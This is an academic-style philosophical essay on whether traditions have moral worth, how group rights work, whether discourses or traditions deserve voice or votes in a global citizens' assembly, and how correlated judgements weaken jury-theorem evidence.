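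The step from "this culture makes valuable acts possible" to "this culture is valuable in itself" is doubtful. Vuille points out that matter also makes valuable things possible. Without it there would be no coffee, films or music, and nothing could replace it, but nobody thinks this makes matter good in itself. Someone who enjoys a coffee enjoys the coffee, not the matter it contains. Likewise, Vuille says, someone who admires a painting admires the painting, not the culture that made it possible.

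Taylor could reply that matter is a condition of everything, good or bad, whereas a culture helps to determine what a particular good is. The rules of chess, unlike the wood of the pieces, are part of what makes a move checkmate. This seems a fair answer, but a condition can be this closely connected to a good without being good itself. We can value courage, which requires danger, and forgiveness, which requires wrongdoing, without thinking that danger or wrongdoing is good in itself.

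Keba objects to the same step for a different reason. On his reading, Taylor values culture because it is a background condition of agency, the capacity to choose and act. But culture has background conditions too. Some cultures treat death as a release from sorrow, others as a defeat, and others as a natural event. All are interpreting the same biological fact, which limits how they can interpret it. No culture could regard death as salty, for example. If the conditions of agency are valuable as such, then facts like this must also be valuable, and Keba thinks it is arbitrary to stop at culture. Valuing every precondition of choice would not help Taylor, because his theory would then give no guidance on what to protect.

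This works well against the argument from agency in general, but less well against Taylor's claim about particular goods, since death is common to all cultures and can't explain why only some people value guardianship of a forest. Anyone who values that guardianship has a reason to want the tradition behind it to continue, but the reason comes from the guardianship. Taylor has not shown that the tradition has value beyond the good things it makes possible.

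### Peoples, collectivities and group agents

Other philosophers make bolder claims about groups, though mostly about groups of people rather than bodies of ideas. Many legal systems give groups rights to govern themselves or protect their cultures, and Miodrag Jovanović asks what moral outlook would make sense of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his answer is value collectivism, and he concludes that the law should protect the irreducibly collective interests of groups that, unlike companies and trade unions, exist before the law recognises them.

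Laws can show that legislators treated groups as valuable, but not that they were right to. Legislators might also have passed the same laws for the sake of the people in the groups. So Jovanović's position needs other support, perhaps from the kind of judgement people make about the burned poem.

Dwight Newman's theory covers more kinds of groups. He calls a group a *collectivity* if it has central values, a structure that settles who belongs, and an identity that survives changes in membership. Hockey teams, churches, corporations and cultural groups can all qualify. A collectivity's interests are whatever makes its own life go better, and they can differ from what its members want. For example, a football club that exists to win matches has an interest in dropping a weak player who wants to play. But Newman also holds that individual well-being is what ultimately matters, so he offers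 less support to value collectivism than his talk of a group's life suggests.

Seymour wants liberals to abandon ethical individualism, the view that people have an identity prior to their moral commitments, that individuals are the ultimate sources of moral worth, and that autonomy is the most fundamental liberal value. His main target is Kymlicka, who defends the rights of minority cultures on the grounds that individuals need a culture to give them a range of options to choose from. Seymour replies that a single culture containing everyone alive would meet that need, so it can't be a reason to protect each existing culture.

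Kymlicka could add that people want their own culture to survive. But some people care more about their religion or politics than about their nation, and if preferences decide the matter, every group that anyone cares about has a claim. Seymour therefore argues that cultural diversity helps the human species to survive, and that the survival of the species is good in itself, alongside the good of individuals. On this view, peoples have a moral worth that does not come from how much individuals value them.

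On this argument, a people matters for the sake of the species, which is a curious way to have worth of its own. If a single world culture turned out to be safer, the argument would support assimilation. Seymour also gives no evidence that diversity helps the species survive. His criticism of Kymlicka is stronger than his alternative, because it shows how hard it is to infer "this culture must continue" from "people need some culture".

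Most philosophers of group agency think that an organisation can deserve blame but has no rights based on its own value, because it cannot feel anything. Collins, in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, argues that these two beliefs are in tension. A complex machine could meet List and Pettit's conditions for blame by facing a morally important choice, judging the options and controlling what it does. Yet blaming the machine would be pointless, because it couldn't feel remorse. So deserving blame seems to require something like sentience. If organisations do deserve blame, they must have something like sentience too, which Collins argues they acquire from their members. The usual reason for denying them such rights then disappears.

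Collins concludes that groups have a limited range of rights justified by the group's own moral value, although whether these rights exist depends on what human beings think and do. Lovett and Riedener, by contrast, base what people owe to organisations on the interests of individuals. A sceptic can also reverse Collins's argument and say that if blame requires feeling, and a company feels nothing, then people should blame its managers and not the company.

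None of these four theories clearly covers a tradition of thought. Collins requires a group to have committees, commands or some other way of forming attitudes, so her argument might apply to the Catholic Church but not to Catholic social teaching. Newman instead requires a structure that settles who belongs, and nobody can say exactly who counts as a Confucian. Seymour defends peoples that share a language, a history and a set of institutions. He classes traditions and ideas about the good life separately, as part of a culture's "character", and thinks a liberal state must not impose any one of them.

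Jovanović comes closest, because he requires neither offices nor a membership list. But he values a group of people, and a people can survive a complete change in its beliefs. Extending his view to traditions means claiming that a body of ideas and practices has inherent value, as do the people who carry it on. Collins mentions in a footnote that being "an important cultural artefact" might be another basis for rights. This basis would suit a tradition much better than borrowed sentience does, but she does not develop the idea.

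### "Its" right or "their" right

Individualists can answer Taylor without denying anything he says about language or friendship. They can use the political theorist Peter Jones's distinction between two conceptions of group rights, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls corporate and collective. On the corporate conception, a group holds a right as a single entity, much as a person does. On the collective conception, several people together hold a right that none of them holds separately, and the moral standing behind the right belongs to those people.

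Joseph Raz gave the most influential account of collective rights in this sense. He sets three conditions:

- *Human interests*: the right exists because an interest of human beings justifies putting someone under a duty.
- *A public good*: the interest is one that people have, as members of a group, in a public good, and they have a right to that good because it serves this interest.
- *Insufficiency alone*: no single member's interest in the good would be enough to justify the duty.

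Suppose heavy traffic makes a city dangerous to walk in. One pedestrian's safety probably would not oblige the city to build a network of walkways, but the safety of all its pedestrians might. They would then have a right together that none of them had alone, and we could explain that right without supposing that the group has interests separate from those of its members.

Walkways are the easy case, because each pedestrian could use them alone. Denise Réaume, a legal theorist, uses the term *participatory goods* for goods that a person can enjoy only if others enjoy them too, such as friendships, team games and parties. She argues that if anyone has a right to such a good, it must be a group. A violinist can have a right to join in an orchestra, but only the orchestra can have a right to play as an orchestra. James Morauta objects that an individual right to a participatory good is at least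 conceivable. A man could have a right that others speak his language with him whenever he insists, which would be unfair to them but not contradictory.

Whoever is right about this, a good that people can have only together need not matter for the sake of anything besides those people. A party needs several guests, but when it goes well, only the guests benefit. Vuille similarly concludes that "this friendship is good for the pair" adds nothing to "it is good for each of them". The same reasoning applies to living within a tradition. A ceremony for the ancestors may require a whole community and still matter because of what it means to the people who take part. This reply is hard for Taylor to answer, because one can accept his account of how shared goods work and reject only what he infers from it.

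Under the collective conception, a right belongs jointly to the people who now share a tradition, so every birth, death or change of mind produces a slightly different set of right-holders. That makes it awkward to say that a single people has had a claim to its land for centuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may matter little in practice, as long as the members' interests stay much the same.

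Small traditions face a bigger problem, because Raz thinks the size of a group affects both whether it has a right and how much weight that right has. In a global assembly, the interests of Māori people in their philosophy would then count for little beside those of much larger populations. But Raz also allows outsiders' interests to support a right. Journalists are entitled to protect their sources partly because the public benefits, and a group might have rights over its culture partly because other people have an interest in its survival. For a small tradition, outsiders' interests could provide most of the justification for such a right.

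*Group rights and shared interests* argues that this middle position is unstable because it can't explain what sharing an interest adds. The paper considers two possible explanations. The first is that sharing turns many weak interests into a new, weightier one, as an orchestra produces something more than separate sounds. But people with the same interest are more like musicians all playing the same note, which only gets louder. If a new interest did emerge, it would belong to the group itself, which is what the corporate conception holds. The second explanation is that sharing simply means more people benefit. That can justify a duty, but the right then follows from the duty instead of grounding it, and it seems to belong to the individuals.

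This is a serious problem for a theory of rights, but a less serious one for the organisers of an assembly. They only need a good enough reason to include someone, and many small interests can add up to one whether or not they count as a "group right". A value individualist could therefore drop the term and lose very little.

### Two ways for a tradition to end

Suppose the last forty people who hold an old philosophy about duties to ancestors live in one valley. They know its texts and the main objections to it. They are secure enough to carry on, nobody is pressing them to stop, and they know what giving it up will mean. Over a few years, all forty conclude that the philosophy is mistaken and abandon it. They stay in the valley and keep their language. Nine centuries later, the texts are still in a library, but nobody has believed them since the forty gave them up.

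| View | When the forty give it up | When only the treatises remain | Support for a seat afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raz and Jones | A loss only if outsiders or later people miss something | No adherents hold a joint right, but readers have an interest in the texts | Only for the sake of living or future people |
| Taylor | A loss, if what the philosophy made possible was good | Those goods are gone unless people revive the practice | Little, unless people want to revive it |
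| Jovanović, extended to traditions | A loss even if nobody is worse off | Depends on whether ideas have worth without believers | Possible, if they do |
| Newman | A loss to a collectivity, if there was one | No members, so no collectivity | None |
| Seymour, extended to traditions | Humanity becomes less diverse | The texts preserve some of the diversity | Weak, since an archive might do as well |
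| Collins | Any rights the group had end with it | No members to supply anything like sentience | None, unless cultural artefacts have rights |

Individualists can easily explain the peaceful ending. The forty had an interest in living by the philosophy and no longer do. Habermas's point that a culture has to convince each generation also fits, since these people were free to reject the philosophy and did. But if we add that no outsider or later person would ever have cared about it, individualists face a difficulty, because they must then say that nothing of ultimate value disappeared, just as they must about the poem.

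A value collectivist can say that something valuable disappeared even though the forty chose well and lost nothing themselves. That isn't absurd, but she also has to say what they should have done. If the philosophy's worth gave them a strong reason to continue, they should have kept up ceremonies they no longer believed in. Réaume notes that some participatory goods depend on willing participation, and a philosophy that everyone only pretends to hold has probably lost most of what made it valuable. The more plausible version of value collectivism allows people to regret the ending and record what they can, without holding that anyone had a duty to prevent it.

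The treatises raise a harder question for her, which is where a tradition's worth lies. If it lies in the living practice, it ended when the practice did, even though the texts survive. Taylor's comparison with language suggests this view, since a language exists in the speech that keeps recreating it. But if the worth lies in the ideas, it survives in the texts. A philosophy with no adherents would then have as good a claim to a seat as one with millions, as long as its books survived. Most people who want to include traditions would reject that result. To avoid it, they have to make a tradition's worth depend on living people, which brings them much closer to the individualists.

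Even if a living tradition has worth of its own, it doesn't follow that it should have a seat. People protect valuable paintings with museums and laws without giving them a vote. A tradition's worth is a reason to protect it, so it supports giving the tradition a voice mainly when a decision puts the tradition at risk. If an assembly were considering a ban on temporary forest closures, for example, someone could reasonably speak for the practice of rāhui. But the assembly in the opening case has a different question to answer, and a valuable tradition can still be wrong about ancestors and descendants. Its worth gives the members no reason to accept its answer. They would have to judge its arguments, which are no better when forty people believe them than when they survive only in a library.

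## The case for representing ideas as well as persons

If having more believers doesn't make an argument better, its chance of being heard shouldn't depend on how many believers it has. But it does when assembly members are chosen by lottery. A view that one person in a hundred holds would be missing from about a third of assemblies of 105 members. If the members split into discussion groups of fifteen, it would be missing from about six groups in seven. So there may be a reason to represent traditions that doesn't depend on whether they have worth of their own.

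Dryzek and Niemeyer make this kind of case for discourses. They begin with the singer Bono, who said that he represented many people in Africa who had no voice and had not asked him to represent them. They think he is best understood as claiming to represent a discourse about Africa, in which Africans are victims of an unjust world and can appeal to the conscience of the rich. They add that this discourse may be only weakly present in Africa. The example shows that people already represent ideas without being elected. It also shows the danger that a famous speaker can shape how the world sees people who never chose him.

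### Hearing every vantage point

One argument for representing ideas as well as persons is that decisions improve when people with many different views can criticize them. This argument draws on a line of thinkers that includes John Stuart Mill, who wanted a "Congress of Opinions", and the philosopher of science Karl Popper. A government tries a policy, critics point out what is wrong with it, and the government tries something else. This requires every kind of critic to be present, but not necessarily in proportion to their followers, because once one person has explained that a fence will block the deer, nine more people explaining it add little.

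Proportional representation can even do harm. Dryzek and Niemeyer cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on *group polarisation*, the tendency of a group that already leans one way to move further that way after discussion. Suppose twelve people are discussing how long to close a forest, and nine initially favour a short closure. If each person contributes one new argument for their own side, the group will hear nine arguments for a short closure and three for a long one. The members may end up wanting a shorter closure than any of them wanted at first, though each has responded sensibly to what they heard. Representing the opposing arguments well from the start is meant to limit this effect.

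Polarisation isn't always a mistake, however. If nine of twelve jurors lean towards acquittal because the evidence is weak, discussion may make them surer, and they may be right. Equal representation can also distort a discussion. Dryzek and Niemeyer mention experiments in which Weaver and colleagues found that the weight of a message depends more on how often people repeat it than on how many people present it. They use this finding to argue against proportional seats, but it also suggests that one persistent speaker could make a view seem better supported than it is. An assembly that gave every view a speaker would therefore have to limit how long each one spoke.

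On this argument, a view can deserve a place even if nobody holds it. The Catholic Church, for example, used to appoint a Devil's Advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood. Dryzek and Niemeyer say that the number of saints rose sharply after Pope John Paul II abolished the office. Even if the abolition caused the rise, this doesn't show that the Church's decisions got worse, because the Advocate may have been keeping out deserving candidates. An appointed critic may also argue less well than someone who holds the view. A Māori philosopher will usually know the argument from whakapapa, and the replies to the standard objections, better than a member who agrees to argue the Māori side.

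The number of vantage points has no obvious limit, so organisers need a way to choose which to include. The political theorist Iris Marion Young assumes that people in similar social positions have similar perspectives, and would choose representatives by studying social structure. Dryzek and Niemeyer prefer discourses because researchers can identify and describe them directly, for example with Q methodology, which groups people by how they rank a set of statements. Traditions are in some ways even easier to identify, since many have texts, teachers and a record of past disputes. But a view that is easy to identify isn't necessarily worth hearing, and the assembly may most need a new idea that only a few people can yet put into words.

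### One person, several discourses

Another argument is that nobody can represent a whole person. A nurse's union speaks for her interest in better pay, while her church may speak for her views on euthanasia. Drawing on discursive psychology, which studies how shared ways of talking shape thought, Dryzek and Niemeyer add that the discourses a person holds help to form her mind, so a conflict between them is a conflict within her. A forester may think about timber yields at work and, at home, about what she owes her grandchildren. She can reflect on both ways of thinking, but she can't step outside every discourse at once. Groups are divided too, so a single representative for women, for example, may miss some of the ways women understand their own interests.

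Dryzek and Niemeyer make a moral argument that a value individualist could accept. If individuals matter, and each of them holds several discourses, then representing all those discourses represents the individuals more completely. The argument doesn't require discourses to have moral standing of their own. Dryzek and Niemeyer give the example of a government employee who prefers party Y on moral grounds but votes for party X because he might lose his job to Y's budget cuts. His vote reflects his fear of losing his job but not his moral preference. They say that deliberation that included both would represent both sides of him.

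This example is not ideal, because a fear of losing one's job is closer to an interest than to a discourse, a distinction they draw themselves. But the example of the forester would have worked just as well.

A liberal may object that autonomous people should settle their inner conflicts before they seek representation, because autonomy includes choosing which of one's reasons to act on. Dryzek and Niemeyer reply that requiring this in advance may force people to repress part of themselves, which is a poor way to respect their autonomy. That seems right about discussion, since the forester may need to hear both sides argued well before she can make up her mind. But it doesn't help with the final decision, because she still has to vote one way or the other, and separate votes for each side of herself would cancel out. The objection therefore leaves a case for representing her discourses in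 the discussion, but not for giving them votes.

The argument from divided selves also has a limit that the argument from criticism does not. A woman who left a strict church twenty years ago may still sometimes catch herself thinking in its terms. She has settled the matter, and she would be annoyed to learn that organisers had included the church's doctrine to represent her more completely. They could still include it because it might contain a good objection, but they couldn't claim to be doing so on her behalf.

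### When there is no electorate

Theories of representation usually define the people first and then ask who should represent them. Dryzek and Niemeyer point out that this approach fails when power lies with international organisations, or with networks of officials, companies and campaigners, that have no matching electorate. Global elections to the board of the World Trade Organization are conceivable but not feasible in the foreseeable future. Member states send delegates, who represent their populations only very indirectly, and some of those states are not democracies.

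Even without an electoral roll, people can ask whether an organisation has to respond to a range of discourses. In 2008 Dryzek and Niemeyer thought that the World Trade Organization was guided by a single discourse, market-oriented neoliberalism, and that responding to others, such as those of antiglobalisation activists, would make it more democratic. There are also usually few discourses on an issue, so a group small enough for real discussion could include them all. Discourses also differ over who counts as the people, whether everyone alive, as a cosmopolitan holds, or always some narrower group, as a nationalist does. In the opening case, an argument from whakapapa would include the dead and the unborn, whom no electoral roll could list.

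The global assembly of 2026 weakens part of this argument. Its organisers brought together individuals from around the world without holding an election, which makes representing persons look more feasible than it did in 2008. The other eight billion people did not authorise the 105 participants, just as Africans had not authorised Bono. But the assembly shows that organisers do not have to choose discourses on the grounds that representing persons is infeasible. This fits the modest version of the proposal, since Dryzek and Niemeyer do not claim that representing discourses is always better than representing individuals.

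### How traditions test themselves

Alasdair MacIntyre gives a deeper reason to listen to traditions. He thinks people get from them both their arguments and their sense of what a good argument is. In a passage from *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* that Mars Hill Audio reproduces, he says that standards of justification emerge from a history, and that people justify them by showing how they fix the defects of earlier standards in the same tradition. For example, a doctor who distrusts a treatment tested on only six patients is applying a standard that would not have been obvious to every intelligent person in the past. Doctors came to accept it after trusting many treatments that did not work.

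MacIntyre concludes that there are "rationalities rather than rationality", and that nobody can reason from a position outside every tradition. Lutz (2019), in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions*, explains that people first learn to reason from a tradition and may then change it by what they discover. They usually change it when something goes badly wrong, in what MacIntyre calls an *epistemological crisis*. His 1977 essay *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* (MacIntyre, 2012) begins with ordinary cases. A man who believed that his employers and colleagues valued him highly suddenly loses his job. Another is rejected by a club whose members he thought were his close friends. Each has to work out what happened and how he misread the signs for so long.

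A tradition can get into the same kind of trouble. According to Lutz, its adherents come through a crisis only if they can do three things:

- *Solve the problem* that caused the crisis.
- *Explain the failure*, by showing why their earlier account was open to it.
- *Keep the thread*, by fitting the solution and the explanation into the larger story that the tradition tells.

Sometimes they can't do this, but the adherents of a rival tradition can. The first group then has a reason, by its own standards, to think the rival tradition is better. *MacIntyre Narrative Rationality and Faith* describes a conversion of this kind as a move towards greater intelligibility, not an irrational choice. So one tradition can defeat another without a neutral judge.

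MacIntyre's favourite example is Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, who studied both Augustine's theology and Aristotle's philosophy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, Aquinas could therefore see where the two traditions contradicted each other, and how each revealed strengths and weaknesses in the other. On MacIntyre's reading, Aquinas still offered each of his answers only as the best anyone had reached so far.

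Something similar could happen on a small scale in the opening case. Suppose one member believes that all duties come from bargains for mutual benefit. Her theory explains why neighbours should not poison each other's wells. But she also believes that people should leave forests standing for those who will live in two hundred years. Those people can give her nothing in return, so her theory does not explain a duty she herself accepts. A Māori speaker can offer her an account of that duty, and can suggest that her theory leaves it out because it treats people as strangers until they make a deal. She might repair the theory, perhaps by asking what people would agree to if they did not know which generation they belonged to, but she is unlikely to try unless someone shows her the problem.

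MacIntyre accepts that traditions can decline. He thinks Catholic thought did so for centuries after Church authorities condemned Aristotelian teachings, including some of Aquinas's, at Paris and Oxford in 1277. Lutz remarks that, on this view, leading thinkers damaged their tradition with changes they took to be improvements. A tradition's age is therefore weak evidence that it is right. Its record of problems, failed answers and repairs is better evidence, and someone who knows that record can describe it to an assembly.

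### What a poll would lose

Suppose two people tell a pollster that they favour closing the forest for a year. A ranking of preferences leaves out their reasons, as Edelman and colleagues pointed out. On MacIntyre's account, adding a box for reasons wouldn't be enough. One might write "because we are guardians", and the pollster still wouldn't know what guardians should do when their own families need timber, how earlier guardians settled that question, or what would persuade this person that the closure had been a mistake.

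Polls also question people one at a time, which is when MacIntyre thinks they reason worst. *Alasdair MacIntyre's Critique of Liberalism* (Gorelangton, 2019) lists the errors MacIntyre expects from people without partners to correct them: they misjudge their own character, hold on to infantile desires and have unrealistic ideas about their possible futures. This overstates the problem with polls a little, because the people who answer them have usually been arguing with friends and relatives for years, but it is a good reason not to treat a first answer as final.

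Dryzek and Niemeyer note that opinion surveys miss marginal discourses that the designers did not anticipate. If a questionnaire asks how much each household would pay to protect a forest, someone who thinks a forest is not the kind of thing that has a price can only write zero or skip the question.

The history of Thomism, the tradition that follows Aquinas, suggests that a good summary of each tradition would not solve these problems. When Pope Leo XIII called for a revival of Aquinas's thought in 1879, few scholars had studied Aquinas at length, and teachers needed textbooks quickly. Some students moved on from the textbooks to Aquinas himself, but Lutz says that in far too many cases the textbooks became an obstacle to recovering his way of enquiring, because readers learned the answers without the questions. A ten-page briefing on Māori philosophy could easily have the same effect on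 an assembly. A speaker can at least reply to questions that the briefing's author did not foresee.

These objections apply more strongly to polls than to assemblies chosen by lottery, whose members talk for many hours and can correct one another. But an assembly may still lack anyone who knows the relevant tradition from the inside.

### Reserved seats and bad ideas

An individualist can reply that ideas don't need seats, because people can express them. Any member who finds the argument from whakapapa convincing is free to make it, and the organisers can invite a Māori philosopher as a witness. This is partly right, because one competent speaker is enough to make an argument, whether or not that speaker formally represents the tradition.

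But organisers can't count on such a speaker turning up. Dryzek and Niemeyer observe that a random draw has to be large to guard against missing a relevant discourse, and that large groups find it hard to deliberate. Balancing the draw by age, education and ethnicity doesn't solve this, because people who differ in those ways may still think alike. Witnesses can present some of the missing views, but a witness who speaks on the first morning will probably have gone home by the time the members draft their recommendations, and a misunderstanding may only show up in the draft. A seat, unlike a hearing, gives a representative the right to stay, ask questions and answer back, none of which requires a vote.

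A more worrying objection is that an equal hearing may make a bad idea respectable. If every discourse gets a speaker and the same amount of time, someone who tells the assembly that people have duties only to descendants of their own race will have as long as the Māori philosopher. Dryzek and Niemeyer expect deliberation to change some discourses. Their evidence comes from Niemeyer's study of a citizens' jury on an environmental issue. By the end, adherents of a discourse meant to calm the anxieties of both sides had moved towards a more clearly preservationist position.

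This support is thin because it comes from a single jury, and the discourse that changed was a mild compromise, not a hateful doctrine. Polarisation would also produce roughly the same movement towards a clearer position if the jury already leaned that way. As another safeguard, Dryzek and Niemeyer expect speakers to connect particular interests to general principles, which they think could curb racist demagogues. It might stop crude ones, but a skilled one will find a principle that sounds general, such as "every people should look after its own".

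Organisers can limit the damage a speech does by letting someone answer it immediately, but they can't do the same with a vote. If every discourse had an equal vote, the racial doctrine would count as much as any other, however badly its speaker had lost the argument. So this objection is a reason to be careful about which views get a voice, and a much stronger reason not to give views votes.

### Whether traditions can argue with one another

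MacIntyre's theory creates a further difficulty, because if each tradition has its own standards of reasoning, their representatives may have no common ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Comparative Philosophy* calls the extreme version of this worry radical incommensurability, the view that the questions and answers of one tradition cannot be meaningfully stated in another. MacIntyre argues that the Confucian and Aristotelian traditions are ultimately incommensurable, despite some agreement about the virtues, because each has its own standards of interpretation and explanation. If MacIntyre is right, a Confucian and an Aristotelian could agree that children should respect their parents but have no shared way to settle what to do when a parent is in the wrong. Sim (2009) responds to his claim in *Categories and Commensurability in Confucius and Aristotle*.

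Some critics conclude that MacIntyre is a relativist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he answers that every tradition's teachings are tested against the world, and that experience can show a theory to be false. This works well for some claims. For example, people who deny that walkers spread the kauri disease may have to reconsider if trees keep dying beside the paths. It works less well for moral claims, since the dying trees could not show that the living owe nothing to their ancestors. The test for moral claims is whether a tradition fails by its own standards, and MacIntyre concedes that this does not happen often.

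A blog post, *Roots of a project on method* (2018), suggests that MacIntyre should give up incommensurability. MacIntyre drew on two philosophers of science, Thomas Kuhn, from whom the idea comes, and Imre Lakatos, who explicitly rejects it. The post's author is moving towards Lakatos and thinks the barriers between traditions should be lower. The case of Aquinas seems to support this, because he could hardly have used Aristotle to find weaknesses in Augustine if neither had made sense in the other's terms. MacIntyre could reply that Aquinas learned each tradition from the inside, but that took years of study, and members of the 2026 assembly had 42 hours.

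An assembly may not need shared standards to reach a decision. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe "working agreements", in which people support the same action for different reasons and accept each other's reasons as morally legitimate. For example, a Māori guardian and a timber company's forester could both vote to close a diseased forest. This helps only when their different reasons support the same action. If the forester wants to reopen the forest as soon as the disease is under control, and the guardian thinks it needs longer, they still have no shared standard for deciding when to reopen it.

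MacIntyre's work can be used to support a global assembly, but he would probably not have wanted one. Gorelangton reports that he thinks debate about ends is sterile unless the participants already share some further ends, and that it belongs in households, schools, workplaces and other local settings. MacIntyre calls modern states "giant utility companies", and a world assembly would be even further from the fishing villages and farming cooperatives he admires. One can accept his account of what traditions contain and still think he is too pessimistic about deliberation among strangers. The 2026 members agreed on 22 recommendations about food and climate, although it is easier to agree on policies than on what people owe their ancestors.

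If the pessimists are even partly right, voting between traditions would settle very little. The losing side would have no reason, by its own standards, to think it was wrong. Letting the representatives speak could still be useful, because each might learn which problems the others can't solve.

### Voice and votes

A *voice* is a right to speak, question others and have them respond, while a *vote* is a share in determining the outcome. The argument that every vantage point should be present to criticise a policy is an argument for voice, because an objection serves its purpose once the members understand it. Dryzek and Niemeyer leave open how their "Chamber of Discourses", a body of discourse representatives, should reach decisions, mentioning both voting and consensus. But they see no justification for letting representatives veto decisions that affect their discourse, a power that Young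 would give to oppressed groups.

A few votes can come close to a veto. Suppose an assembly of 105 adopts only proposals that 85% of its voting members support. Sixteen opponents can then block a proposal. If the organisers add ten representatives of traditions, each with a vote, blocking takes 18 opponents, so if all ten representatives object, they need only eight other members to join them. Under a rule of full consensus, any one representative could block a proposal.

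The best reason for giving traditions votes is that people can easily ignore a speaker who has no vote. The members could listen politely to the Māori philosopher and then carry on as before. If they might need her vote, they would have to take her seriously. But they might do so by offering her a concession on another recommendation, without having to understand her argument. The organisers could get closer to what they want by requiring the assembly to publish a reply to each main argument it rejects.

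Power can also damage the thinking that made a tradition worth hearing. Public Discourse reports MacIntyre's concern that the coercive apparatus of modern states interferes with enquiry into the human good. He saw something similar in the universities of early modern Europe. Most enforced conformity, and according to Lutz, he thought the most fruitful enquiry mostly went on elsewhere. The risk is smaller for an advisory assembly, which has much less power than a state or a university, but it grows if governments promise to act on its decisions.

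Dryzek and Niemeyer allow one exception across borders, where they can imagine giving a Chamber of Discourses substantial or even final authority if no other kind of representative institution is available. That could be reasonable if the alternative is to leave a decision to officials who all think alike. The exception doesn't apply to the opening case, where 105 people are already in the room and can vote for themselves.

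## Whether agreement between separate traditions is evidence

Speakers for different traditions will sometimes agree. Suppose a Confucian, a Catholic, a Buddhist, a liberal and a Māori philosopher all tell the assembly that living people should leave forests standing for their descendants. Their reasons differ, and the members can judge each of those reasons. But the agreement itself might also be evidence that they are right, as it is when five doctors who have never met make the same diagnosis. If so, the members need to know how much weight to give it, and whether agreement from a tradition with a billion adherents is stronger evidence than agreement from one with a few thousand.

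### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known theorem about whether agreement is evidence in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) states it for an odd number of voters who judge independently and are each right with the same fixed probability, above one half. The more voters there are, the more likely the majority is to be right, and with enough voters it is almost certain to be.

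If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time among three voters and about 98% of the time among 105, because some people's mistakes cancel out others'. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* that among 100,000 voters who are each right only 51% of the time, the majority would be wrong less than once in a billion decisions.

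No real electorate is that good, and Dietrich and Spiekermann mainly blame the assumption of independence. Stopping voters from talking to one another doesn't make them independent. In their example, a government asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from communicating. But they have all read the same figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and they interpret those figures with the same theories. If one is wrong, the others probably are too. Even weather that gives them all a headache could make them more likely to err together.

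Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore assume only that voters are independent once such common causes are held fixed, and that circumstances help voters more often than they mislead them. On these assumptions, larger groups still do better but never become infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that circumstances limit the accuracy of even a huge group. If the shared evidence misleads people on one question in five and helps them on the rest, such a group will get about one question in five wrong.

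Adherents of a tradition read the same texts, learn from the same teachers and grow up with the same examples of good and bad conduct, so their beliefs have many common causes. Students who knew Aquinas only from the same textbook would tend to misunderstand him in the same way, and adding ten thousand more students who used that textbook would do little to expose the mistake.

### Counting people who err together

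Statisticians have a standard correction for correlated errors. It converts the number of people whose errors are correlated into the number of independent people who would be equally informative. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) traces this correction to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey samples.

Each judge scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If each is right with probability *p*, each score has variance *v* = *p*(1 − *p*). Any two judges' scores have correlation ρ, which is also the correlation between their errors.

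1. The average score of *m* independent judges has a variance of *v*/*m*.
2. The total score of *n* correlated judges has a variance made up of *n* individual variances of *v* and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρ*v*. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of their average, *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*.
3. The two averages are equally precise when these variances are equal, which happens when *m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

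This *m* is the effective number of independent judgements. It equals the number of people when ρ is 0, and it is always 1 when ρ is 1. When ρ is between 0 and 1, *m* rises towards a limit of 1/ρ as the group grows.

| Who is judging, if ρ = 0.1 within each tradition | Effective number |
|---|---|
| 40 people in one tradition | 8.2 |
| 1,000 people in one tradition | 9.9 |
| 5,000 people in one tradition | 10.0 |
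| 1,000 people in each of five independent traditions | 49.6 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between people's errors limits how much their agreement counts as evidence. If each person is wrong 40% of the time, learning of one person's mistake raises the chance that another is also mistaken only from 40% to 46%. A little deference is enough to produce this correlation. In the opinion-leader model, which *Bridging Dependence* (2026) connects to standard measures of correlation, each follower sometimes copies a leader and otherwise judges alone. If the leader and followers are equally reliable, the correlation between two followers is the square of the chance of copying. Adherents who copied their founder on just under a third of questions would therefore have a correlation of about 0.1 and count as no more than about ten independent people, however many there were. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in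 *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, similarly found that the upper limits on what dependent sources can provide "tend to be remarkably low".

The economist Krishna Ladha extended the jury theorem to correlated voters in 1992. His result, which Arrhenius and Markström set out, gives a minimum for the chance that a majority is right. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the minimum is 29% for 5,000 members of one tradition and 67% for 5,000 people spread equally over five independent traditions. The real chances may be much higher, since the minimum is often loose, but the comparison shows how much correlation lowers it. Kaniovski (2008) found that adding members to a positively correlated jury can make it less likely to reach the right answer, up to a certain size.

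This affects whom the assembly should include. If all 105 members came from one tradition, their effective number would be about 9. If 21 came from each of five independent traditions, it would be 35.

It also affects how to weigh people's opinions. Suppose a million people in one tradition and a thousand in each of four others give their opinions. If every opinion counts equally, the large tradition decides almost everything, and the result is worth about ten independent judgements. Giving each tradition's average equal weight raises that to about fifty. So, as evidence, large traditions deserve nearly equal weight whatever their size, which supports Dryzek and Niemeyer's rejection of proportional seats. It doesn't follow that traditions should have equal votes, because people may have a claim to an equal say regardless of how informative their opinions are.

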